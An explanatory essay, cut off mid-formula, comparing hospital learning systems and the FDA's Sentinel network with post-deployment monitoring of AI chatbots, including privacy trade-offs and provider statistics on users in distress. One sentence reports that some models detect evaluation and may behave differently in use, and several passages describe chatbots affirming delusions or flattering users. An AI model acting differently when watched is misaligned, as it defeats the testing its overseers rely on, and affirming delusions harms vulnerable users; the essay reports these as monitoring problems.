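# Can AI systems be monitored for harm the way a learning healthcare system monitors care, without centralising user data?

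## What a learning healthcare system is and how the comparison with AI works

A learning healthcare system continually turns data from routine care into knowledge that changes care. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, introduced the idea in 2006, and health systems in several countries have since tried to put it into practice. The same records can show both whether a treatment works and whom it injures. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel network, for instance, looks for drug harms across many insurers and hospitals, each of which keeps its own records.

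AI companies and their customers have a similar problem. Models are tested before release, but some harms appear only in ordinary use, and much of the evidence is in conversations that users expect to stay private. Could companies and their customers look for those harms the way medicine looks for the harms of drugs, without gathering everyone's conversations in one place?

### Where the idea came from

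The 2006 proposal came from the Institute's Roundtable on Evidence-Based Medicine, a group of hospital executives, insurers, drug makers, officials and patient advocates. In their charter, reprinted in the workshop report *The Learning Healthcare System* (Olsen, Aisner and McGinnis, 2007), the members called for a system that would "drive the process of discovery as a natural outgrowth of patient care". They also set a target that by 2020, 90 percent of clinical decisions should reflect the best available evidence.

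Later writers often quote a different definition, which the roundtable produced in 2012 under a new name. It appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Best Care at Lower Cost* (2013) and describes a learning system as one that aligns science, information technology, incentives and culture for continuous improvement, gives patients and families an active part, and captures new knowledge "as an integral by-product of the care experience". The word "by-product" matters most for the comparison with AI. A learning system uses data that staff already had to record to treat the patient, whereas researchers in a clinical trial collect data in order to learn something.

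The idea of a learning healthcare system was a response to the slow, one-way path from research to practice. Researchers published a trial, and doctors either adopted the result or didn't. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. A 1982 trial showed that giving them after a heart attack cut deaths by at least a quarter, but by the mid-1990s doctors were prescribing them to only 30 to 50 percent of these patients. Beta-blockers took 25 years from the first results to come into general use, and this was one of the successes, supported by professional guidelines, public scoring of health plans and financial incentives.

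Little information came back from the bedside to researchers. Participants at the 2006 workshop complained that randomised trials took too long, cost too much and left doubts about whether the results held for ordinary patients. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), the United States was then spending about 0.1% of its health budget on finding out what works best. Some participants also wondered whether linked clinical records might take over some of the monitoring of drugs already on the market.

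### The cycle in a hospital

In *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI*, Curcin, Delaney and colleagues describe a cycle in which staff collect data from routine practice, analyse them and use the findings to change care. Staff then measure the changed care, which supplies data for the next round. The paper argues that the same group of clinicians, analysts, managers and patients should work on a problem throughout the cycle, whereas in ordinary quality improvement one team often does the analysis and another the implementation.

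One example is a project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which its team described in *A sustained quality improvement program reduces nephrotoxic medication-associated acute kidney injury* (2016). Some common medicines, including certain antibiotics, can damage the kidneys of children in hospital, and doctors often miss the damage. From September 2011, the hospital screened its electronic records for children who were taking several of these drugs at once, or who had spent days on one especially risky type of intravenous antibiotic. Pharmacists then recommended a daily blood test of kidney function for each of these children. The results went back into the records, where the team could see whether injuries were falling.

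Exposure to the drugs fell by 38% and kidney injuries across the hospital fell by 64%. These gains lasted four years, according to *Impact of a Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Medication-induced Kidney Injury* (Stoudemire, Akil and colleagues, 2026). When nine children's hospitals adopted the method, injuries fell by less, 23.8% in preliminary data cited in *Pediatric Acute Kidney Injury*.

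Stoudemire's team tried a cheaper version at the University of North Carolina, in which a pharmacist worked through a daily report by hand, but the results were harder to interpret. The number of exposed children fell from 11.3 to 6.6 per 1,000 patient-days, but the share of them with a kidney injury rose from 23.0% to 38.2%. The most likely reasons are that staff tested more often and found injuries they would previously have missed, and that doctors took lower-risk children off the drugs, which left the sicker ones in the count. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 2.6 detected injuries per 1,000 patient-days before the change and 2.5 after it. We can't tell from these figures whether the programme prevented very few injuries, or prevented a fair number and detected more of the rest. Anyone who starts monitoring AI models more closely should expect the same problem, because the number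 of recorded harms can rise simply because people are looking for them.

### Putting clinical AI into the cycle

Some researchers already want to use this loop for medical AI. In *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2019) argued that hospitals would have to retest and recalibrate AI software when they installed it and periodically afterwards. Curcin and colleagues (December 2025) go further and propose the learning health system as the proper setting for deploying clinical AI. Their example is an algorithm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital would track true and false alerts, deaths from sepsis, how fast clinicians respond, and adverse events. If false alarms were wearing staff out, the group in charge would change the alert threshold, test the change in the next cycle, and retire the tool if it did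 not improve.

This is a proposal, and Curcin and colleagues acknowledge that it describes an idealised system, while many institutions have only some of the parts. They also acknowledge two problems that better organisation would not solve. A wrong reading of a cancer scan may not be discovered for months, if ever. A model can also affect the evidence used to check it. If only the patients it rates as high-risk get the confirming heart scan, nobody finds out about the patients it wrongly rated as safe.

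Still, a hospital has an advantage over most AI companies because the same record can include both the sepsis alert and what happened to the patient afterwards. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot usually sees only the conversation.

### Logs, providers and deployers

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to a computer that runs the model, and the answer comes back. The log is the stored record of what the user sent and what the model replied or did. It typically includes the time, the account, the model version and any documents the user pasted in. If the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks by operating software, the log can also list the steps it took, such as opening files or running commands. Logs therefore contain a lot of personal information, some of it about people who never used the model.

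The provider is the company that runs or supplies the model. The deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses a provider's model in its own work. The user is the person who interacts with the model. A company can fill several of these roles or share one with other companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and supplies the application, whereas the French company Mistral developed a model that Microsoft hosts on its own servers.

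Post-deployment monitoring means watching how an AI system is used and what it causes after its release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives three purposes for it: to check that a system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to catch unexpected consequences when people use the system in a new setting. Testing before release can't do all of this. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, testers can't imagine everything users will try, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

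As in the hospital's loop, what monitors find should then improve the design and testing of the next system. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google, divides monitoring between developers and the organisations that adopt the product. Developers watch for technical instability and for drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. The adopting organisations watch whether the product is safe in their own workflows or, for consumer products, how people use it and whether they come to harm. In medicine, practice was well behind this as of 2025. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for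 surveillance after deployment.

The parts of the two systems line up roughly as follows.

| Learning healthcare system | Deployed AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | User | The person harmed may be someone else, such as the patient of a doctor who used the model |
| Hospital | Deployer | A person using a chatbot at home has a provider but no deployer |
| Treatment | Model version | Providers replace versions quickly, and deployers add their own instructions and tools |
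| Health record | Log | A health record can follow a patient for years; a log usually stops when the conversation or task does |
| Adverse event (a harm that follows treatment) | AI harm | Medicine has standard codes for diagnoses; AI has no agreed list of harms |

The mismatch over treatments is already a problem for medical regulators. Curcin's group reports that in Britain a medicine stays in use for 37 years on average, while the average life cycle of a medical device is 18 months. A safety system that needs several years of data to assess a drug will still finish in time to help patients. If it took that long to assess a model version, most users would have already moved to another.

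The provider has no close counterpart in medicine. A drug manufacturer is the nearest, but a provider that hosts its own model receives something very like a transcript of each use, many millions of times a day, while a manufacturer receives no such record when a doctor prescribes its drug.

### What "centralising user data" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different arrangements, and the objections to each are different.

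"Centralising user data" can mean three things. A single provider may store all its users' logs on its own servers, where a thief or a court could obtain them all at once. Several organisations may also put their logs in one place, for example if a regulator asked every large AI company to copy its conversations into a national database. Somebody could then link one person's activity across services, and the data would be held by a body the user had never dealt with. The phrase may also mean that employees, contractors, researchers or officials can open individual conversations and see what a named person wrote. This is probably what many users fear most, and it can happen without anyone moving the data.

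Each of these can happen without the others. A provider can store logs and let only software examine them. Companies can add up their counts of a particular harm without exchanging logs. An investigator can read conversations at a hospital without copying them elsewhere. So a promise that a monitoring scheme "does not centralise data" is unclear unless the scheme's operators specify which of the three they have ruled out.

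Health records and chatbot logs also differ in where they start out. Each hospital, clinic and insurer creates its own records when treating patients or paying for their care, so a safety network that leaves the records in place preserves an existing separation. A hosted chatbot has no such separation between the provider and its users' conversations, because each message has to reach the provider's computers before the model can answer. Stein and colleagues note that the model's host receives and processes the usage data even when another company builds the application, although users and application developers often expect the host not to look at it. The open questions are how long the provider keeps the logs, who or what may examine them, and whether anyone links them to other companies' logs.

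Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are an exception. When a hospital or a private citizen runs one on their own hardware, no log reaches the developer. Stein and colleagues expect that collecting usage data at scale from so many small hosts would be difficult. This helps protect privacy but makes harms harder to find with any method that relies on a provider seeing the traffic.

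A developer that receives a conversation also may not know what happened as a result. Rao and colleagues report that developers often do not know how customers use their models unless the deployers tell them, and that privacy commitments to business customers can block the sharing of logs. If a hospital's doctors use a hosted model to draft discharge summaries, the provider's computers process the text of each draft, but the hospital's records show whether the patient later came back with the wrong medication. For AI, then, the dispersed data are mostly the outcomes. To learn whether a bad draft hurt anyone, somebody has to connect the provider's log with the hospital's health record, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that data silos between organisations may limit this kind of monitoring.

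## How medicine looks for drug harms while records stay where they are

American drug regulators also depend on scattered records. Each insurer has prescription records and hospital bills only for the people it covers, and no organisation has them for everyone. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied mostly on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected harms. It still collects their reports, but *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases* lists several gaps in them. People report only some harms, and the reports don't show how many patients took the drug, so a hundred reports of bleeding could mean that a drug is dangerous or just that many people take it.

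In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that would actively look for harms in the records of 100 million people. The FDA built Sentinel and announced in 2016 that it was running at full scale, according to FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. Sentinel's data partners, which are insurers and health systems, keep their own records, run the FDA's programs on them and send back the results. This arrangement is called a distributed data network. The FDA hoped Sentinel would become "a cornerstone of a learning healthcare system", in the words of DIA's *FDA's Sentinel System* (2019).

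As of April 2024, the partners had current records on 128.7 million people, according to *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), which the Sentinel Operations Center prepared with the FDA. The report also gives a total of 371 million patient identifiers in data going back to 2000. Some people probably have several identifiers, because a patient who changes insurer can get a new one and the partners do not merge their files.

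### One query from start to finish

A study of blood thinners shows how researchers use the network to answer a question. Several newer pills prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form, but all can cause bleeding. No randomised trial had compared these pills with one another. An earlier study of Medicare patients aged 65 or over had found that rivaroxaban had a worse balance of benefit and harm than the other newer pills. Bradley, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, asked whether the same was true of younger patients.

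Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Insurers store their records in different ways, so each partner converts its own into a common data model, a shared format that lets the same program run unchanged on everyone's data. The model uses codes already used in American healthcare, such as ICD codes for diagnoses and National Drug Codes for medicines. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, the partner removes or masks direct identifiers during the conversion. The partner then runs a program that checks for missing values and contradictions between tables. Staff at the Sentinel Operations Center, which coordinates the network, compare the new data with the previous delivery and send back questions before they approve the data for use.

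Bradley's team then had to turn "does this drug cause more bleeding?" into rules that a program could apply. Patients entered the study on the day a pharmacy first dispensed one of the drugs to them at the standard dose. They qualified only if they had a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, had been insured for the previous six months and had received no blood thinner in that time. A bleed counted only if it was the main diagnosis for a hospital stay. Earlier validation studies of such rules had found that when the codes indicated a stroke, the patient had actually had one in 88 to 95 percent of cases. Follow-up ended when the patient had the outcome, stopped the drug, switched to another, left the insurer or died.

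The coordinating centre puts rules like these into a standard program and posts it on a secure network. Each partner retrieves the program, reviews the code, runs it on its own records, reviews the output and returns the output to the centre (HDRN Canada, 2024). A partner can therefore object before the program runs and again before any output is sent. According to the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016), this design protects privacy and also avoids complicated contracts between institutions.

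The five partners that ran the blood-thinner program were four national insurers and one state Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. Doctors had not prescribed the drugs at random, so the program had to account for differences between the patients before comparing the drugs. Acute kidney failure was almost twice as common among apixaban patients as among rivaroxaban patients (8.3% against 4.6%), so a simple count of bleeds would have been biased against apixaban. The program used each patient's history to estimate how likely they were to receive each drug, and gave more weight to patients who had received the less likely one. After weighting, the two groups closely matched on every characteristic the team had adjusted for.

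The centre can now estimate the effect without seeing the patients. Bradley and colleagues cite a method that Shu, Yoshida, Fireman and Toh published in 2020 for fitting a weighted survival model across several sites without sharing individual records. When there are only two drugs to compare, the estimate needs just four numbers for each day of follow-up on which somebody bled. In its simplest form, one site's contribution is

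Σ [ d₁β − (d₀ + d₁) log(n₀ + n₁e^β) ]

where d₁ and d₀ are the weighted numbers of rivaroxaban and apixaban patients who bled on that day, and n₁ and n₀ are the weighted numbers still under observation. The centre adds up the contributions from all the sites and finds the β that makes the total largest. Then e^β is the hazard ratio, which says how many times as high the rate of bleeding is on rivaroxaban. The margin of error needs a few more sums of the same kind.

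Suppose that on day 30 one insurer is still following patients with a total weight of 900 on rivaroxaban and 1,500 on apixaban, and that a rivaroxaban patient with a weight of 1.1 bleeds. The insurer can return the row "1.1, 0, 900, 1,500". The centre doesn't need the patient's age, diagnoses or other medicines, because the weights already account for them.

The combined analysis compared about 58,000 rivaroxaban patients with 96,000 apixaban patients. The rivaroxaban group had nearly twice the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding, at 10.0 against 5.4 cases per 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), with a hazard ratio of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.39). The two drugs prevented strokes about equally well. Patients taking a third drug, dabigatran, had a higher stroke rate than either group, a difference the earlier study had not found in older patients.

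This is good evidence, but not as good as a trial. Insurance claims don't show who was taking over-the-counter aspirin, which also causes bleeding, and doctors may have chosen between the drugs for reasons the claims don't record. The standard tools could not fit one model for all three drugs, so the team ran three separate comparisons, after checking on Medicare data that this shortcut reproduced the earlier results. The work was also slow. The records ended in February 2022, the team analysed them between December 2022 and August 2023, and the paper came out in April 2026.

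### What the returned numbers can still reveal

A small enough count can identify someone. If a table shows that one woman in her thirties in a certain town took a rare drug and then attempted suicide, her neighbours may know who she is. Data holders therefore often blank out any count below a threshold, a practice called small-cell suppression. The agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not let researchers publish counts of 1 to 10 from its data.

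A single blanked cell can often be worked out from the rest of the table. If the table gives a total of 40 patients and shows 33 in one of two groups, the hidden group has 7. To prevent this, the holder has to blank a second cell or remove the total.

Someone can do the same subtraction across two reports. Bradley and colleagues list 20,188 dabigatran patients in one comparison and 20,163 in another. The difference of 25 is harmless here because the team built the two groups separately, so neither necessarily contains the other. But if the second group had been the first with one small town left out, subtracting every line of one table from the other would have produced a medical profile of the 25 patients from that town, even though each table could have passed a small-cell check by itself.

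Suppressing small counts also conflicts with the survival calculation above, where most rows describe one patient's bleed. An insurer that deleted every row with fewer than 11 bleeds would have almost nothing left to send. The coordinating centre therefore has to see finer detail than a published table would show, and patients have to trust the centre with it.

Partners normally send the centre only counts, but the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* allows them to send information about individuals when a question requires it, such as which people received a certain vaccine on certain dates. They must first remove names, street addresses, record numbers and similar identifiers, but they may leave in the town and zip code. Sentinel also has a tool for retrieving individual patients' medical histories when a statistical alert looks worrying.

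Sentinel also protects records by limiting who can query the network. According to the Sentinel Initiative, only the FDA, contracted partners and organisations that go through a programme called IMEDS can do so. This makes the subtraction attack much less likely, because an attacker needs to choose the queries or at least collect many overlapping answers. A company that let thousands of outside researchers query its chatbot logs would need stronger protection than Sentinel has.

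### Four related networks

Other health networks have made different choices about where the records sit and who may query them.

| Network | Where the records sit | Who may query them |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | With US insurers and health systems | The FDA, contracted partners and users of IMEDS |
| Vaccine Safety Datalink | With the US health systems that take part | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and researchers at those systems; outsiders by application |
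| OHDSI | With data holders in many countries | Anyone may propose a study, and each holder decides whether to run it |
| DARWIN EU | With data holders across Europe | The European Medicines Agency and other public authorities, through a coordination centre |
| OpenSAFELY | In the data centres of the companies that supply record software to English family doctors | Researchers with an approved project |

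OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) is an open research collaboration that maintains a common data model. DARWIN EU uses the same model to answer questions from European regulators.

Unlike the other systems, OpenSAFELY began with records that were already centralised, because two software companies stored those of most English patients. It may be the most useful example for AI, since a chatbot provider also starts with centralised data. Its designers restricted who could read the records. A researcher writes an analysis using made-up records, and the system runs the code on the real ones inside the company's data centre, so the researcher does not browse them. Staff check the tables before releasing them, and the public can see the code and a log of what ran.

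The Vaccine Safety Datalink is closer to Sentinel, but it concentrates on vaccines and checks some of them repeatedly as doses accumulate. One of its best-known findings concerns MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In 2007 the committee that advises the US government on vaccines preferred MMRV to separate injections. It withdrew that preference in 2008, according to *Varicella vaccination in Europe*, after monitoring data from the CDC and the manufacturer suggested a higher risk of febrile seizures (fits brought on by fever).

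Later estimates supported the warning. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* reports that the combined vaccine caused about 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses (confidence interval 2.6 to 5.6) in the second week after vaccination, or about one for every 2,300 doses. According to *Real-World Safety of Concurrent Measles–Mumps–Rubella and Varicella Vaccination in Korean Infants*, the risk among American one-year-olds was nearly double that of separate injections. A family doctor might never give enough doses to notice such a difference.

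In January 2023 the CDC and the FDA announced that the Datalink had also detected a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over in the three weeks after Pfizer's bivalent Covid vaccine, which targeted two variants of the virus. The agencies checked Medicare records, the veterans' health system, Pfizer's own safety database and data from other countries, and did not find the same increase. They left their vaccination advice unchanged. The Datalink worked as intended in both cases, because its signals are meant to prompt investigation. But the agencies could settle the stroke question quickly only because they had other databases to check. A single AI company that found a worrying pattern in its logs might have no other data to check it against.

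### What Sentinel could and could not answer

Sentinel completed 784 analyses between 2016 and late 2025. They contributed to 12 changes to drug labels, four public safety warnings and one product withdrawal, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting between the agency and drug companies. These numbers are modest partly because many of the analyses only described how doctors were using a drug, and others were reassuring. In 17 of the 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act.

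In one case, FDA staff came across a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low after treatment with a beta-blocker. Because one case could prove little, the FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took these drugs and how often their blood sugar fell. It combined the results with other evidence and added a warning to the labels of the whole class. Sentinel helped the FDA judge how much the harm mattered, but it was a doctor who had discovered it.

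Sentinel has also helped remove precautions. Clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, can destroy white blood cells, so from 2015 the FDA required doctors to document regular blood tests. Sentinel provided data on how many patients had the tests and how many developed this side effect. After an advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use, the FDA ended the requirement in 2025.

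The network has had less success in finding unsuspected harms. Its TreeScan software searches a large range of diagnoses at once for any that are unusually common after a drug. In a trial on semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, it raised alerts for nausea and diarrhoea, which doctors already knew about, and for obesity, which is a reason for taking the drug. Across all the products the FDA has screened with TreeScan, two alerts led to a formal inquiry, and the agency closed both at the first stage. The drugs may have had no hidden harms to find, but Sentinel's record still supports checking specific suspicions much more strongly than it supports a general search.

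Before the FDA orders a manufacturer to study a risk, the law requires it to decide whether it could study the risk with Sentinel's main analysis system instead. The Sentinel System (2024) reported that from 2016 to 2021 the FDA decided it could not for 197 of 330 safety concerns. The FDA took on the other 133, and had closed 54 of them by the time Maro, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the system's first six years.

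The reasons for these refusals are useful to anyone planning a similar network for AI. The Operations Center counted them for 2022 to 2024, leaving out concerns about pregnancy, which have their own difficulties. A concern could have several causes:

| What was missing | Safety concerns affected |
|---|---|
| Clinical data such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Any adequate code for the condition | 43 |
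| A validated rule for finding the condition from codes | 25 |
| Information found only in doctors' notes | 25 |
| Long enough follow-up | 25 |
| A link to another data source | 21 |
| Enough patients | 3 |

Sentinel almost never lacked patients. It lacked information about what had happened to them. AI providers are likely to have the same problem.

A rule that identifies a harm accurately in one setting may not do so in another. Eight of the failed concerns involved a rare brain infection. Researchers had a rule for finding it in claims, and 90% of the cases it picked out were real. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a new rule developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the people who would be taking the drugs. An AI company has the same problem when it tests a harm detector on one group of users and applies it to another.

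Software that reads doctors' notes could fill some of the gaps, but its accuracy varies a lot. In a Sentinel project at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a program that looked for suicide attempts scored about 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its findings that are right. For sleep-related behaviours such as sleepwalking, it scored about 0.31.

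### The FDA's plan to centralise Sentinel

The FDA now plans to abandon the distributed design. On 5 November 2025, it told drug companies that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would move the data to a single platform that staff across the agency could use. Two weeks later, it added that its own employees would run the analyses directly and that the platform would include laboratory results and text from medical records. The stated goals are efficiency and the flexibility to respond to emergencies. Nothing in the minutes suggests that the distributed network had leaked patients' data.

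As of July 2026, the Sentinel Initiative still described a system in which partners contribute through the Operations Center, so the change may not happen soon. Vaccine monitoring may also change, because a federal plan for research into vaccine injuries includes an updated monitoring system (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

This weakens the case for treating Sentinel as proof that distributed monitoring is good enough. Leaving the records in place probably made it easier for insurers to join, and the network answered hundreds of questions that way. But its owner now wants richer data and faster access, and has decided to get them through a central platform. Earlier, when Sentinel set up a smaller network with detailed medical records, it had already chosen partners partly for their ability to share raw data with its researchers.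 An AI network could face the same pressure to centralise once its first simple counts led to questions that counts couldn't answer.

### The conditions that made it work

Hospitals already used standard diagnosis codes to get paid, so Sentinel could use those codes without having to persuade hospitals to adopt a standard. The codes were too crude for 43 safety concerns, and a larger network would not have solved that problem. People describe their troubles to a chatbot in their own words, so a network for monitoring AI would first need agreed categories of harm and then a reliable way to assign them.

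Sentinel's data also showed when each patient started a drug, because the pharmacy recorded the date and the number of days' supply. Without that date, the blood-thinner team could not have told whether a bleed came before or after the first pill. Logs of hosted AI usually include the time and the model version. Sentinel could not assess nine concerns because it lacked data on over-the-counter medicines. AI monitoring would have a similar gap for open-weight models.

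The evidence of harm came from third parties. A hospital that treats a bleed records it whether or not anyone suspects the drug, and the manufacturer does not control the record. Insurers also know who is still covered, so if a covered patient has no hospital bill for a bleed, they probably did not have a serious one. A chatbot log provides no comparable evidence, because a user who stops writing may be well, bored or in hospital.

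Sentinel also relies on the same insurer usually having both the prescription and the hospital bill. Each partner can then compare drug with injury by itself, and the centre only has to add up the results. If the drug is in one organisation's files and the injury in another's, somebody has to match the individual people before adding up totals is any use. Sentinel could not study 21 safety concerns because they needed a link to other data, such as causes of death, that was unavailable. For most AI harms, the record of AI use and the record of the harm would normally be held by different organisations.

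The FDA had the authority to ask the questions and a reason to use the answers. Congress required it to create Sentinel, and it can change a drug's label or order a manufacturer to carry out a study. Sentinel could also operate without each patient's consent, because the law treats it as public health surveillance. Insurers might have built a shared format without the FDA, but they would have had little reason to keep answering questions about other companies' drugs.

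Finally, the blood-thinner study could combine patients prescribed the drugs at any time from October 2010 to February 2022 because the drugs had not changed. AI models don't last that long, but a provider has far more users and could observe more people in a day than the study did in eleven years. The larger number of users would make up for a model's short life if the harm appears quickly and somebody records it, but not if the harm takes years to develop, as many cancers do.

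## Deciding what counts as harm and where it would be recorded

To compare blood thinners, Bradley's team needed a case definition, an exposure and a denominator. The case definition, their rule for what counted as the harm, was a hospital stay with bleeding as the main diagnosis. The exposure, or suspected cause, was a first prescription for a particular drug. The denominator was the amount of use in which the harm could have happened, measured in person-years.

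Anyone monitoring AI needs the same three things, and researchers have so far made more progress in naming harms than in counting them. In August 2026 Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often false statements, bias and flattery occur and how they affect users.

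Some harms are much easier to define and count than others. A hospital tool missing broken bones is near the easy end of the range, while a chatbot worsening a user's delusions is near the hard end.

### A missed fracture

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. A patient comes in after a fall, the software marks nothing, the doctor sees no fracture either, and the patient goes home with a broken wrist. The log contains the image, the time, the software version and the result "no fracture", so it looks like the log for a healthy wrist. The hospital discovers the mistake only if a radiologist later rereads the image, or if the patient returns in pain and a second X-ray shows the break.

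A workable case definition might be a patient in whom the software found no fracture, but a radiologist's report or a new X-ray showed one in the same place within 14 days. A shorter period would miss patients who put off coming back, and a longer one would pick up fresh injuries. The exposure is the software version and its sensitivity setting. The hospital should also record whether the doctor saw the result before deciding, because a result the doctor hadn't seen can't have influenced the decision.

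The right denominator for an error rate depends on the question. If the software misses 20 fractures in 10,000 X-rays, it fails in 0.2% of uses. But if only 1,000 of those X-rays showed a fracture, it misses 2% of fractures. A hospital choosing between two products needs the second figure, since the first depends on how many uninjured people get X-rays.

The hospital can do most of this with its own records. It will not know about patients who go elsewhere, though their insurer might, and nobody will know about those who never seek more treatment. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. The hospital could also have radiologists reread a random sample of X-rays the software had cleared, to find missed fractures without waiting for patients to come back.

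### A worsened delusion

When a conversation involves delusions, the log records what was said but little about what happened as a result. It may show a user writing that strangers are sending coded messages, and the chatbot agreeing. It usually can't show whether the user had believed this for years, was writing a story, or later acted on the belief. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes users' accounts of such delusions. The wait in the headline happened away from the chatbot, so a log would show it only if the user mentioned it later.

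The people who could record the outcome are scattered. A relative may notice that the user has stopped sleeping, a psychiatrist may record a hospital admission, and an employer may know only that the user stopped coming to work. Sometimes none of them sees the warning signs. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her conversations contained the warning signs, but her family learned of them too late.

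The word "worsens" also makes the case definition harder, because it is a claim about cause. A count of users who seem delusional shows how many people with such symptoms use the chatbot, but some would have had them anyway. Counting replies that encourage delusions measures only the model's behaviour. Measuring the harm requires counting the people who became more ill and comparing them with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or who used a different version.

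### What providers have counted

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of distress to look for and how the model should and should not respond. Outside mental-health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then estimated how often the signs appeared in real use:

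| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society converted these rates into 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, which implies 800 million users. ChatGPT has grown since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion in September. If the rates had stayed the same, a billion users would mean 700,000 and 1.5 million people a week, respectively.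 But OpenAI has changed the model several times, and its mental-health updates of February and May 2026 give no new rates.

The figures describe the state of users, so they can't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show more than one sign. The weekly figures also can't be converted into yearly ones, because they don't show whether the same people are counted each week. The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

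OpenAI also measured the model's replies, and estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about severe symptoms by 65%. But it did not say how common such replies had been before, so outsiders can't work out how many people in a crisis received one. In a set of more than 1,000 test conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%, but OpenAI chose those conversations to be difficult and warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use.

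Even experts disagree about which replies are satisfactory. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins. The ratings can still be useful, but a small difference between two model versions could come from the choice of raters.

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that risked distorting users' picture of reality, or leading them to judgements or actions at odds with their own values. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

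That is 0.077%, which should not be compared with OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the exchange itself seemed risky. Someone who has twenty conversations in a week and shows signs of psychosis in one of them counts as one person in OpenAI's figure, but that would be one conversation in twenty in Anthropic's.

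Anthropic's measure is closer to harm, but it still mostly measures risk. The study found some evidence of outcomes because some users came back and described what they had done. The Decoder quotes one who wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". A provider can learn about outcomes this way only from people who return to the chatbot and mention them.

Another approach is to test different models with the same simulated users. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental-health crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. Simulations allow a fairer comparison than real logs, since different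 models attract different users, but they can't measure what happens to real people afterwards, such as whether they are hospitalised.

### Why most flags for a rare harm are false

To find rare harms in millions of conversations, a provider needs software that flags possible cases, but even very accurate software will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 5 in every 100,000 conversations are harmful. The software flags all 5, but it also wrongly flags 100 harmless conversations, about one in a thousand. Then 5 of its 105 flags, or 4.8%, are correct.

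In general,

share of flags that are true = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

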